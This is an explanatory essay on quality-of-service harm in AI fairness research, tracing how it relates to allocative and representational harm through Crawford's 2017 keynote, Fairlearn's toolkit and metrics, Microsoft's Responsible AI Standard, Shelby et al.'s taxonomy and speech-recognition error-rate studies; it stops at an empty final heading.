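# Quality-of-service harm as a category in AI harm taxonomies and fairness toolkits

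## Allocative and representational harm, and whether the pair is enough

A quality-of-service harm occurs when an AI system works less well for some people or groups than for others. Common examples are speech recognition that makes more mistakes with one dialect and facial analysis that fails more often on darker skin. The term comes from research on algorithmic fairness, where it was added to an older scheme that had only two kinds of harm, allocative and representational. Researchers still disagree about whether it is a separate kind of harm, a special case of an older one, or only a sign that harm may follow.

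Much of this sorting happens in harm taxonomies, which are lists of the kinds of harm that AI systems can do. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), Shelby and colleagues built one from 172 pieces of computing research to help people look for possible harms more systematically. A developer can go through the list and check whether a system could cause each harm. A taxonomy also lets researchers count the work on each kind of harm and find gaps. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) sorted 146 papers on "bias" in software that handles written language. They found 30 papers that gave allocative harm as a motive, but only four that offered a way to measure or reduce it.

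The categories also matter for fairness toolkits, software that measures how a model's behaviour differs between groups and may adjust the model to reduce the difference. The toolkit that Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* describes takes each person's group, the model's predictions and the correct answers, and returns an error rate for each group and the gap between the best and worst rates. That gap is a performance disparity, a measured difference that may or may not harm anyone. Toolkit builders have to decide which measurements go with which harms, so a dispute over categories can change what the toolkit shows a developer.

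### The 2017 distinction

The two-part scheme dates from the autumn of 2017. Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach contributed "The Problem With Bias: Allocative Versus Representational Harms in Machine Learning" to *Measure, Model, Mix*, a SIGCIS conference on the history of computing, held in Philadelphia on 29 October. Crawford's own list of publications credits all four, though later writers often credit only two. The idea reached machine-learning researchers that December, when Crawford, then at Microsoft Research, gave a keynote called "The Trouble with Bias" at NIPS (now NeurIPS) in Long Beach, California. According to WIRED's *Artificial Intelligence Seeks an Ethical Conscience*, the meeting drew nearly 8,000 researchers, and the talk contained almost no equations.

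In her keynote, as quoted by Gizmodo (2017), Crawford said that an allocative harm occurs when a system "allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource". Her example was a bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women. Blodgett and colleagues later made explicit that the system must allocate *unfairly* between social groups. A bank that refuses a loan to someone who plainly cannot repay it also withholds a resource, but that alone is not an allocative harm.

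Under Crawford's definition, a system does representational harm when it reinforces "the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity", whether or not anyone loses a resource. Google Photos did this when it labelled Black people as gorillas. Crawford also cited Latanya Sweeney's finding that searches for names common among Black Americans brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who sees such an advertisement may pass over the applicant, in which case the harm is also allocative. Crawford argued that the association with crime does harm even if no employer sees it.

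She contrasted the two kinds of harm, according to the publisher Packt's notes on the talk. Allocative harm is immediate. It occurs in discrete transactions, at a particular moment of decision, and is easy to quantify. Representational harm is diffuse and cultural. It affects attitudes and beliefs over the long term, and researchers find it hard to formalise or track.

Crawford and her three co-authors wanted to correct the field's focus on economic harm. In a Microsoft Research podcast (2018), she said they had gone through the existing computer science papers on bias and found that the papers mostly looked at economic harms: who gets a job, bail or credit. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) suggest, plausibly, that this is because people can measure allocative harm and more readily agree that it is harm.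 *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) attributes a bolder claim to the keynote, that biases which cause representational harm are at the root of every allocative harm. If that is right, a lender who equalises loan approvals has not removed the bias that made them unequal.

The complaint applied better to some fields than to others. In the survey by Blodgett and colleagues, 58 papers offered techniques for addressing stereotyping, compared with four for allocation. But many authors still seemed to think that representational harm needed further justification. About 16% of the papers named a representational harm alongside a more distant allocative one, typically a stereotype that might later affect CV filtering, and many of these used the distant effect as a justification without measuring it.

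So the pair began as a protest against neglect, which is a different ambition from listing every harm there is.

### A dictation program

In a hypothetical example, a dictation program gets one word in twenty wrong for speakers of a country's standard dialect and one word in five wrong for speakers of another dialect. After dictating a 500-word letter, a speaker of the standard dialect has 25 mistakes to correct, while a speaker of the other dialect has 100.

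Neither of them has applied for anything, and the program has made no decision about them. It has not depicted anyone either, since its output is a letter about, say, a broken boiler, with some wrong words in it. Crawford's contrasts do not settle which kind of harm this is. The mistakes are immediate and easy to count, which is how she described allocative harm. But there is no moment of decision, and the trouble comes as hundreds of small failures over months, none worth a complaint, which sounds more like slow, diffuse representational harm.

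Crawford's keynote had already covered cases like this. Packt's notes on it list five types of representational harm, including recognition, which covers a Nikon camera that mistook Asian faces for blinking ones and HP software that had difficulty with darker skin. Recognition in the narrow sense is a technical matter of whether the software finds the face, while in the broad sense, according to the notes, it concerns respect, dignity and whether the system works for you. The scheme therefore included unequal performance from the start, but under representational harm and without its own name.

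### The case for two categories

A defender of the pair can argue that unequal quality is a form of unequal allocation. Both speakers pay the same subscription to save time. At three seconds a correction, the standard speaker spends 75 seconds correcting her letter and the other spends five minutes. On this argument, a working dictation program is a resource, and this one gives more of that resource to one group. A later taxonomy by Rauh and colleagues does list services among the things that a system can allocate.

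Medical examples make the argument stronger because poor performance is hard to separate from withheld care. Suresh and Guttag imagine a model for detecting heart attacks that misses more of them in women because the training records held too few women who had had one. When the model misses a heart attack, the patient may not get the care she needs.

When it seems forced to describe a quality-of-service failure as a loss of resources, a defender of the pair can classify it as a representational harm instead. Software that cannot understand a group's speech behaves as though the group did not exist, and Blodgett and colleagues count failure to recognise a group's existence as a representational harm.

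They also file "differences in system performance for different social groups" under that heading. Barocas and Wallach co-wrote the survey, so two of the four people behind the original distinction apparently saw no need for a third category in 2020. This is limited evidence, because the heading was partly a catch-all, according to a footnote in the survey. Most of the papers that did not deal with stereotyping were too unclear about their aims to sort more finely.

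The survey's discussion of language offers better support. It reports that people transfer their beliefs about a way of speaking to its speakers, and that portraying non-white speakers' language as deficient helped to justify European colonialism. A machine that turns one dialect into gibberish fits into this history of treating some people's language as deficient.

The pair can also be defended on philosophical grounds. In *An Epistemic Lens on Algorithmic Fairness*, Edenberg and Wood (2023) connect allocative harm with distributive injustice, and many representational harms with epistemic injustice, which is the wrong done to people as knowers, for instance when a listener believes a speaker less because of prejudice. They do not argue that these are the only two categories, but someone could build on their work to argue that the two fundamental ways to wrong a group are to give it less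 and to think less of it, and that a third category only describes how one of these came about.

### Private notes and job interviews

In a smaller version of the example, the speaker dictates notes that nobody else will read, such as a shopping list, a dream or the name of a plumber.

She still loses time, so the resource argument still holds. But the case involves no decision or transaction. Nor does the standard speaker's accuracy reduce hers, as one person's job or loan might reduce another's chances, since the firm could improve the program for everyone. (The firm does allocate its engineers' time and its training data, but Crawford's definition concerns what the *system* allocates.) If "resource" means anything useful, then every product defect that falls unfairly on one group becomes an allocative harm, and the category loses most of what distinguishes it. The wider label would probably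 not give the speaker any legal protection either. Edenberg and Wood note that antidiscrimination doctrine applies rather narrowly, to demonstrable allocative harm in employment, housing, education and credit.

The appeal to erasure is weaker for private notes. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines erasure precisely enough to test that appeal. Erasure is the de-emphasis of a target, such as an identity, a language variety or a perspective, in an output that ought to reflect certain knowledge. Under this definition, establishing erasure requires comparing the output with an alternative that would do less to reproduce some undesirable social or historical pattern.

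Some recognition errors erase a group, but many do not. Suppose the program replaces the speaker's dialect verb forms with standard ones. The target is the dialect, the alternative is a faithful transcript, and the pattern is a long history of treating the dialect as bad grammar. That looks like erasure, even if every sentence keeps its meaning. Now suppose the program writes "beings" where she said "beans". A correct transcript would have used the standard spelling and shown no trace of her accent, so the faulty note contains no less of her dialect than a correct one would. Liu and colleagues leave the choice of target open, so her own words could count as the thing erased, but that seems strained for a shopping list.

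One answer is that the speaker reads the notes herself and may conclude that the makers did not have people like her in mind. This could well be the most serious part of the case, but it is a claim about her experience rather than about how anything depicts her group.

Suppose an employer runs recorded interviews through the same program, a second model scores the transcripts, and the applicants with the lowest scores get no offer. The error rates are still one in twenty and one in five, but speakers of one dialect now lose jobs because of them, so the harm is plainly allocative. If a recruiter reads the transcripts and decides that these applicants cannot put a sentence together, the harm is also representational. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (Dev et al., 2021) describes a similar relation, in which a quality-of-service harm can lead to an unequal allocation of resources but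 can also exist without one.

A defender of the pair might reply that without the job interview, the failure is only an annoyance, which a list of harms can leave out. But Crawford rejected a similar argument when she said that the background-check advertisements do harm outside any hiring decision. If a stereotype can harm people with no employer involved, it is hard to see why a failing tool could not. It is still unclear how much lost time and irritation amounts to a harm. A few garbled shopping lists are probably not enough, but errors seem much more likely to count as a harm for someone who cannot use a keyboard and dictates all day, even though the program decides nothing about her.

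### Critics who found the pair too narrow

Crawford herself was soon among the critics. In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) examined preprints of 35 accepted NeurIPS papers to see how researchers responded when the conference asked them to state the possible bad consequences of their work. Some authors considered harm only in connection with war, government or mass disaster, or attributed bad intentions only to users. One paper stated that a failure would confuse engineers and have no negative ethical consequences.

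Boyarskaya and colleagues argued that the prevailing notion of harm, "narrowly construed as either allocational or representational", leaves too much out. They added threats to people's agency or autonomy, and to their physical or emotional well-being. They did not propose quality of service as a category, and they mentioned performance disparities only in passing, in an example about sentiment classifiers that developers built for product reviews and others later used to predict suicidal intent. Still, the dictation program fits their additions fairly easily. The speaker's frustration affects her emotional well-being, and if she starts flattening her accent to make the program work, she gives up some control over how she talks.

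Their evidence does not quite show that the pair was to blame. An author who can imagine harm only in wartime has not considered even allocative harm, and a longer list might not have helped. Boyarskaya and colleagues seem to have thought so too, since they ask less for new categories than for attention to who is affected (including people who never use the system), how people interact with it and when the harm would occur. But the paper does make it difficult to argue that the pair's originators regarded it as complete.

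Three other views avoid stretching the two categories. Fairlearn treats unequal performance as a harm in its own right, even when the system withholds nothing. Shelby and colleagues locate the harm in what users experience when a system fails them. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of AI risks, is among the sources that classify unequal performance as a risk or a warning sign, which leaves open whether anyone has yet been harmed.

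## Fairlearn's view: unequal performance is a harm even when nothing is withheld

Microsoft started Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit, in May 2018, and the project has had independent governance since 2021. Its user guide lists quality-of-service harm alongside allocative harm. Quality-of-service harm can occur when a system works less well for one person than for another, "even if no opportunities, resources, or information are extended or withheld". The guide's examples are varying accuracy in face recognition, document search and product recommendation.

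Under this definition, the speaker with the garbled shopping list can have suffered a harm although nobody refused her anything.

### Where the category came from

Researchers at Microsoft were studying the problem before it had this name. In *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics*, Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues (2017) examined whether Bing, Microsoft's search engine, served some groups worse than others. Their co-authors included Hanna Wallach, who helped draw the allocative–representational distinction later that year. The researchers used two weeks of logs, covering 32 million views of results pages by 4 million people, to compare signs of satisfaction such as how often people rephrased a query. In the raw figures, older users seemed much better served than younger ones. But older users also searched more often for a particular website, which is usually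 a less ambiguous request. After the researchers controlled for such differences, older users seemed only slightly more satisfied than younger ones, and men and women seemed equally satisfied. A performance disparity can therefore reflect what people search for as well as how well the system serves them.

A year later, for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people who worked on machine-learning products at ten companies. If a product manager asked what "fairness" meant, the interviewers said it covered any case where a system performs differently for different groups in ways people may consider undesirable. That definition already fits the dictation program and mentions neither resources nor stereotypes.

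The term was in use by 2019. *Challenges of incorporating algorithmic 'fairness' into practice* (Holstein, Wallach and colleagues, 2019), a set of slides for a conference tutorial, has a separate slide on quality of service, defined as "degraded user experience". One of the illustrations is a Nikon camera, apparently the case that Crawford had placed under representational harm. A table scores three systems against five harms: allocation, quality of service, stereotyping, denigration (insulting a group), and over- or underrepresentation. It marks four of the five for a hiring system that ranks women below men for technical jobs.

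The same five harms appear in Microsoft's *Fairlearn*, a white paper that Sarah Bird, Miroslav Dudík, Wallach and Kathleen Walker published in May 2020. Their example of a quality-of-service harm is a facial recognition system that does not consistently recognise people with particular skin tones. Their example of stereotyping is a translation program that turns a gender-neutral Turkish sentence into "She is a nurse". *AI Fairness Checklist* (Madaio and colleagues, 2020), which Wallach also co-wrote, lists the five harms in almost the same words. Her name on the 2020 survey by Blodgett and colleagues is therefore weak evidence that she thought two categories were enough.

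Later papers cite different sources for the term. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* cites the white paper, while *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* cites a 2021 work by Blodgett. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) cites Blodgett as well as Crawford's keynote.

### What the definition leaves open

Fairlearn does not argue for its claim that unequal performance is a harm even when nothing is withheld. Bird and her co-authors come closest when they remark that even relatively mild harms can add up until they are extremely burdensome or make people feel singled out. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that a few wrong words are trivial, but it supports counting an accumulation of failures as a harm more than counting each one.

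The definition also leaves unclear whom it protects. The user guide compares "one person" with another, but the software compares only groups. Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023), in *Fairlearn*, compare members of one group with members of another. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* has the stricter condition that the system's output must distribute power, status, resources or opportunities in line with a harmful social hierarchy. Suppose the dictation program fails more often for people who own a certain brand of microphone. That could be a quality-of-service harm under Fairlearn's wording, but probably not under the stricter condition, unless owning that brand correlates with something like income.

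The stricter account can distinguish quality-of-service harm from allocative harm by when the unequal treatment happens. In a quality-of-service harm, it typically happens when the system produces its output, as when the wrong words appear on the screen, while in an allocative harm it may happen later, for instance when somebody acts on the output.

The line between allocation harms and quality-of-service harms is hard to maintain in practice. Fairlearn includes information among the things a system can withhold, yet it gives document search as an example of quality of service. A search engine that finds fewer relevant documents for one group has surely withheld information from that group. *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025) adopts a nearly identical definition for marketing and has the same problem. It classifies recommending a suboptimal payment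 card to one group as an allocative harm and giving one group poorly adapted product recommendations as a quality-of-service harm, but a bad card recommendation seems to be both.

The definitions of allocative and quality-of-service harm also differ on severity. Weerts and colleagues restrict allocative harms to allocations that can have significant negative effects on people's lives, and Wallach and Dudík use similar wording in their webinar *Fairness-related harms in AI systems*. Neither sets such a threshold for quality of service. Read literally, these definitions count a garbled shopping list as a quality-of-service harm but don't count an unfairly withheld small discount as an allocative harm. The guide's wording, that quality-of-service harms "can occur" when performance differs, is easier to defend because it allows for differences too small to matter.

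### Impact rather than cause or intent

Fairlearn defines unfairness by its impact on people, not by its causes or anyone's intent, because causes are hard to tell apart and often make one another worse. The dictation program may fail on a dialect because its makers collected too few recordings, or because the people who transcribed the recordings "corrected" the dialect. The speaker has the same hundred mistakes to fix in either case. Fairlearn's descriptions of its functions also avoid the words "bias" and "debiasing".

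This lets a team treat a failure as unfair without first proving that somebody was prejudiced. The cause still matters when the team tries to fix the program. Holstein and colleagues reported in their tutorial that 73% of the survey respondents who had tried to address fairness problems had focused on collecting more training data. More recordings would help if the program had been trained on too little of the dialect, but they would do little good if the same transcribers kept correcting the dialect.

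### How Microsoft's rules separate the two harms

In version 2 of its Responsible AI Standard, a set of rules for its own products, Microsoft (2022) made quality of service and allocation separate fairness goals. A third covers outputs that stereotype, demean or erase a group. The quality-of-service goal applies wherever service might differ between demographic groups and Microsoft could remedy this by building the system differently. The allocation goal applies only to systems that directly affect resources or opportunities in finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare.

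A dictation program for private notes falls outside that list of domains. If Microsoft had written only the allocation and representation goals, its developers could probably have shipped such a program without comparing error rates across dialects. This seems a better argument for the quality-of-service category than anything in its definition.

The two goals also have different tests. For quality of service, a team sets a maximum difference in performance between groups and documents any minimum level that every group should reach. For allocation, it sets only a maximum difference between the rates at which groups receive the resource. Microsoft does not explain why the tests differ, but a plausible reason is that jobs and loans, unlike good dictation, are scarce.

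The quality-of-service goal brings causes back in as "justifiable factors", which are conditions a team documents to explain any remaining gap, such as background noise in speech recognition. If one group dictates in noisy workplaces more often, noise may explain the whole gap, but people in that group still get worse transcripts. On a strict reading of Fairlearn's impact-based definition, that would still be a harm.

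The Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide (Microsoft, 2022) describes a hypothetical system that predicts how long surgery patients will stay, so that staff can assign beds. Patients on low incomes may have a history of leaving early for financial reasons, which leads the model to predict short stays even when their needs are severe. Microsoft classifies this as an allocation harm and states that quality-of-service harm does not apply to the system. Although the model seems to serve poorer patients worse, its predictions may be quite accurate if those patients really do leave early. The problem would then be that the hospital uses past length of stay as a measure of need, which comparing error rates would not reveal.

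Microsoft does not keep the distinction everywhere. Its current *Principles and approach* page covers only how a system allocates opportunities, resources and information in its question under "Fairness", and puts whether a system functions well for people under reliability and safety.

### From harms to formulas

Fairlearn links each of the two harms to a mathematical requirement on the model. In the formulas below, h is the model's decision (1 for yes, 0 for no), T is the correct answer, A is the person's group, and E means the average.

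Demographic parity is the requirement that the model give the positive decision at the same rate in every group. Fairlearn associates it with allocative harm:

E[h | A = a] = E[h], for every group a.

Bounded group loss is the requirement that the model's average error in every group stay below a fixed limit, written ζ. Fairlearn associates it mainly with quality-of-service harm:

E[loss(T, h) | A = a] ≤ ζ, for every group a.

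In an early version of the guide, Fairlearn listed this requirement for models that predict a number. It also works for yes-or-no decisions if a wrong decision counts as a loss of 1 and a right one as 0, because the average loss is then the error rate.

Equalized odds is the requirement that people with the same correct answer have the same chance of a positive decision, whatever their group. Fairlearn recommends it as a diagnostic for both harms:

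E[h | A = a, T = t] = E[h | T = t], for every group a and every answer t.

Suppose groups X and Y each have 100 people, 50 of them qualified, and a model selects 50 people from each group. The last row of the table shows what happens if the model later becomes worse for group X.

| | People selected | Qualified people selected | Wrong decisions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 50 of 100 | 45 of 50 | 10 | 0.10 |
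| Group Y | 50 of 100 | 30 of 50 | 40 | 0.40 |
| Group X, after the change | 50 of 100 | 30 of 50 | 40 | 0.40 |

At the start, demographic parity holds exactly because the model selects half of each group. But it is right about 90% of the people in X and only 60% of those in Y, where it rejects 20 qualified people and selects 20 unqualified ones instead. Bounded group loss with a limit of 0.20 holds for X but fails for Y. Equalized odds also fails, because a qualified person has a 90% chance of selection in X and a 60% chance in Y.

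If the model is choosing people for jobs, those 20 qualified members of Y have lost an opportunity. This looks like an allocative harm, but demographic parity, the requirement Fairlearn pairs with allocative harm, does not detect it. Weerts and colleagues' example of allocative harm is a healthcare system that is less likely to select Black patients than white patients of similar health. That comparison holds need constant, as equalized odds does, so the pairing of harms with formulas is only a rough guide.

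If the model then gets worse for group X until its error rate is also 0.40, the gap disappears, and demographic parity and equalized odds both hold. Nobody in Y gets better service, and 15 more qualified people in X miss out. If a quality-of-service harm is only one group getting worse service than another, this change has removed the harm, which is hard to accept.

Bounded group loss avoids this result, because both groups fail at a limit of 0.20. But it has the opposite weakness, since error rates of 0.01 and 0.19 would both pass even though one group would face nineteen times as many mistakes. The formula sets a minimum level of service for every group, while Fairlearn defines the harm by comparing groups. Microsoft's Standard handles both cases better when a team sets both a minimum level and a maximum gap.

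Developers could produce the bad outcome without meaning to. Some of Fairlearn's algorithms repeatedly reweight the training data and retrain the model until it meets a chosen requirement with as little loss of accuracy as possible. If the data contain too little information about group Y to improve its results, the algorithm can equalise the error rates only by raising group X's.

Demographic parity cannot be applied to the dictation program, because a transcript is not a positive or negative decision, but a limit on the error rate can. If the limit is one wrong word in ten, the program passes for the standard dialect, where it gets one word in twenty wrong, and fails for the other, where it gets one in five wrong.

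### "Easiest to measure"

Fairlearn says its package is most applicable to allocative and quality-of-service harms "since these are easiest to measure". The early version of its guide named the same two harms without giving this reason. A critic can object that the toolkit concentrates on harms that are easy to quantify, and that developers will come to treat those harms as the important ones.

The toolkit's history gives the objection some support. Fairlearn began as code for a research paper on yes-or-no classification. When its makers took it to product teams, they found that such problems were relatively rare and that teams more often needed help with assessment than with the algorithm. Holstein and colleagues had said more generally, in their interview study, that available methods often seemed to shape fairness tools more than practitioners' needs did. Dudík and Wallach co-wrote that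 study, so some of the people behind Fairlearn knew of the problem early.

Bird and her co-authors acknowledged that Fairlearn can reduce stereotyping, denigration or misrepresentation only indirectly, and that it does not deal with justice or due process. Weerts and colleagues add that helping practitioners may sometimes mean advising them not to deploy a system. The user guide includes a warning that introducing a technology can raise the perceived value of things people can quantify over things they cannot, which is close to the critic's complaint.

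These statements answer the charge that Fairlearn's creators think only the harms they can measure matter. But a busy developer with a dashboard for two harms and a paragraph of advice about the others will still be drawn to focus on the first two. Microsoft's Standard has the same imbalance. It recommends Fairlearn for the quality-of-service and allocation goals, and acknowledges that methods for reducing stereotyping and erasure are less advanced.

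Quality-of-service harm can still be hard to measure. In *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities*, Guo, Kamar and colleagues (2019) thought that benchmarks could be enough to reveal quality-of-service problems, while stereotyping and denigration might require qualitative work. But they warned that word error rate, the usual score for speech recognition, may not capture what a tool is like to use. Two groups could have identical error rates but quite different experiences. For example, a profoundly deaf person who relies on automatic captions cannot check them against the sound, so a mistake that a hearing viewer would notice and ignore may mislead her.

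This is awkward for a project that defines unfairness by its impact on people, because an error rate describes only the output, and someone still has to show how the errors affect people. The objection is a good reason not to read the toolkit's coverage as a ranking of harms, but the ease of counting errors is no reason to think that unequal performance is harmless.

### Other toolkits and general-purpose models

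Naming types of harm is more characteristic of Fairlearn than of fairness toolkits in general. IBM describes its AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) as a tool for detecting and reducing unwanted "bias", a word that Fairlearn avoids. AIF360's guidance separates metrics that compare groups from metrics that compare similar individuals. Aequitas, developed by University of Chicago researchers, guides users to a metric through questions about the decision, including whether it punishes people or helps them. Mistakes in punitive decisions hurt people who are wrongly flagged, while mistakes in assistive decisions hurt people who are wrongly overlooked.

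Neither toolkit sorts its metrics into allocative and quality-of-service harms. Aequitas is arguably better for guiding decisions about bail or housing aid, because its questions make the user consider who is harmed by each kind of error. Those questions help much less with dictation, where a wrong word neither punishes nor assists anyone.

All of these metrics are harder to apply when a model has many uses. Bounded group loss requires a correct answer, a measure of error and a known population of users. A chatbot that writes letters, explains homework and summarises medical records has no fixed version of any of these. Holstein and colleagues found this in interviews in 2018, when teams working on chatbots, web search and tutoring software asked for ways to audit whole systems.

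Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that tests of a model alone typically assume a clearly defined use, an assumption they call increasingly untenable. Such tests can show that a speech recogniser has a higher error rate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but how those errors affect people depends on where the recogniser is used. In a courtroom, the errors can enter the official record and affect a case. Raman and colleagues therefore propose that companies supplying models disclose who uses them, and that companies building products on those models report their uses and test them before and after release. They do not propose a required ratio between groups.

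They also describe studies of performance gaps as mainly concerned with representational and allocative harms, so these two older categories are still used even for the cases that Fairlearn's category was meant to cover.

Other researchers have kept the category but measure it differently. *DisaBench* (2026), a test of language models for harms to disabled people, includes quality-of-service degradation among the harms its annotators identified. Software that screens for toxic language does not flag this harm, because an unhelpful answer can be polite. *DisaBench* uses prompts from areas of life where disabled people use these models, and annotators with relevant lived experience. Those annotators disagreed systematically about some other categories, such as pity and erasure.

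## Shelby et al.'s view: the harm is what users go through

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, which appeared in its final form in August 2023, starts with the people affected, whereas Fairlearn starts with a program's output. Renee Shelby and her ten co-authors, most of them at Google, define harms as "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's use. Under this definition, a gap between two error rates is a harm only if someone has such an experience because of it.

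Shelby et al. do not apply the definition consistently. They write that quality-of-service harms occur when systems "disproportionately underperform for certain groups of people" along lines such as disability, ethnicity, gender identity and race. This is close to Fairlearn's definition, and they credit the name to Bird et al.'s white paper. But they add that researchers often think of these harms as what users experience when they deal directly with a system that fails because of who they are. Such users may feel alienated, do extra work or lose the benefit of the system. This list of consequences is the taxonomy's main addition to Fairlearn's definition.

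### Five themes from 172 sources

The taxonomy comes from a scoping review, which maps what a field has written about a topic. In February 2022, Shelby and colleagues began searching a database of computing literature for eight phrases, such as "algorithmic harm" and "data harm". After removing duplicates, they had 85 papers. They found another 125 sources by following citations and searching the publications of non-profits and professional bodies. They excluded 38 that did not fit their criteria or had no full text, which left 172.

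Two researchers read every source and recorded how it described harm, adding a new label whenever they met a new kind. The team grouped the labels into themes, repeated the grouping three times, and preferred names already dominant in the literature. They arrived at five themes: representational, allocative, quality-of-service, interpersonal and societal harms. Interpersonal harms include loss of privacy or control, and societal harms include damage to politics, culture and the environment.

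The initial coding produced 10 different articulations of quality-of-service harm, the fewest of any theme, compared with 11 for allocative harm, 14 for representational harm, 66 for interpersonal harm and 68 for societal harm. These figures count ways of describing a harm, not papers or incidents, so the low number does not mean quality-of-service harm is rare.

The team sorted the 10 articulations into three sub-types, and illustrated each with a remark by someone who had used voice technology:

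- **Alienation** is a feeling of not belonging that arises while using the system. One user said "it doesn't feel inclusive when I have to change how I speak".
- **Increased labour** is the extra time or effort that members of a group need to make a product work as well for them as it does for others. One user described altering their speech to get a clear response.
- **Service or benefit loss** means that the system becomes less useful or useless to them. One user's message came out with the opposite of its intended meaning, which cost somebody else a lot of time.

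The speaker in the dictation example could experience all three, since she has extra corrections to make, may give up and type, and may feel that the program was not meant for her. The remark about the garbled message doesn't fit as well, because the person who lost time was not the user. If the landlord reads in the garbled letter that the boiler is working, the tenant may be cold for a week, but the landlord also loses an afternoon. It is unclear from the taxonomy whether the landlord's lost time counts as a harm.

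### Error rates and speakers' accounts

All three remarks come from one study of how speech recognition errors affect African Americans, *"I Don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive"* by Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021). *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* uses it together with *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* by Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), which Zion Mengesha also co-wrote. The 2020 study tested five prominent systems, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025). Koenecke and her co-authors reported word error rates (wrong, missing and added words divided by words spoken) of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers.

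Speakers' accounts describe how people responded to the gap that the error rates measure. Mengesha's participants reported annoyance, disappointment, frustration and anger. One connected the failures with their race and where they lived, and had noticed that voice technology gave different results when they dropped their dialect, an adjustment linguists call accommodation.

Accommodation can take a lot of effort. Many speakers of African American English leave off the last consonant of some words, so that "cold" sounds like "coal". An earlier study of the Pacific Northwest, cited in *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, found that this dialect feature was the one most often behind recognition errors. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025) describes the dialect as governed by rules, so the omission is not careless speech. To avoid the errors,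 a speaker has to keep pronouncing sounds that her dialect's rules let her omit.

Accommodation can also hide the problem from anyone who measures only errors. Suppose the woman with the dictation program learns to imitate the standard dialect, and her error rate falls from one word in five to one in twenty. The gap disappears from the company's logs, but only because she has changed how she speaks. The program is still as bad at her dialect as before. This seems the best reason to define the harm by what users go through. A test on recordings of people speaking naturally would still reveal the gap, but not how much effort users were making.

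The 2020 error rates are now history. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) reports the same kind of gap in recordings of speakers from the Pacific Northwest. The table gives its word error rates by company, in per cent. (The Yakama are a Native American people in Washington State.)

| Speakers | Apple | Amazon | Google | IBM | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
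| African American | 24 | 9 | 26 | 21 | 20 |
| Caucasian American | 14 | 7 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| ChicanX | 24 | 13 | 21 | 35 | 23 |
| Yakama | 24 | 12 | 23 | 23 | 21 |

On average, the systems made a third more mistakes for African American speakers than for white speakers. The gap was smaller than in 2020, but the two studies used different recordings, so the comparison does not show how much the technology improved. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* describes the gaps as consistent across systems, which its figures do not quite support. IBM's system had the same error rate for African American and white speakers, and Amazon's made fewer mistakes for African American speakers than any other company's did for white speakers.

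IBM's result is a problem for a definition based on experience alone, because users' experience can show that a disparity matters but not that one exists. An African American user who finds one word in five transcribed wrong may reasonably suspect that the system was not built for her voice, especially if she has used Apple's or Google's. Her frustration and extra work are real, but she cannot see that white users get equally bad transcripts. Shelby et al. require a system to underperform disproportionately, so they would presumably not count this as a quality-of-service harm relative to white users.

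### Two meanings of alienation

The taxonomy lists alienation under both representational harm and quality of service. The representational meaning comes from work by Katzman and colleagues on software that labels images. Such software alienates people when its labels do not reflect that their membership of a social group is relevant to what an image shows. For example, it might label a photograph of a civil-rights march "crowd, street, signs". These labels would be accurate but would omit what the march was about.

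In the quality-of-service sense, alienation is the estrangement a person feels while using a system, typically because it works badly for them. The labels for the march could alienate someone who never used the software, whereas a private dictation program can alienate its user without depicting anybody.

The distinction between representational and quality-of-service harms is harder to apply to a search engine. One of Shelby and colleagues' examples of erasure, a representational harm, is a person in a lesbian partnership who searches for lesbian weddings and keeps getting pictures of straight ones. The results erase a group, but the engine has also failed to find what the user asked for, and a straight couple planning a wedding would presumably have no such trouble. Conversely, the examples of quality-of-service alienation include creators whose subjects become invisible because of content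 moderation algorithms, which looks a lot like erasure.

A team that finds the wedding problem has to fix the search results whichever label it uses. The overlap matters more to someone counting harms, because the same complaint could be counted under either label or both.

### From a bad video to a lost job

Shelby and colleagues use the job application video to show how a loss of service can lead to an allocative harm. The case is much like the recorded interviews in the dictation example. The applicant suffers both a quality-of-service harm and an allocative harm, because they received bad service and then lost an opportunity as a result.

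Whether the lost opportunity is allocative depends largely on where it occurs. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* limits allocative harm to areas that affect material well-being, citing Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, so a useless transcript of a shopping list is only a loss of service. The taxonomy also cites Koenecke's study under societal harms, in connection with errors in court transcripts, so the same research on error rates supports two of its five themes.

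This is reasonable if the themes describe consequences, because the same kind of error can have different consequences in a kitchen, a job application and a courtroom. Quality-of-service harm would then be the consequences a person experiences while using the system. But Shelby and colleagues also say that the extra labour of correcting failures shows how allocative and quality-of-service harms are related. A defender of the original pair could take this as a concession to the argument that lost time is a lost resource.

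### How much support the category has

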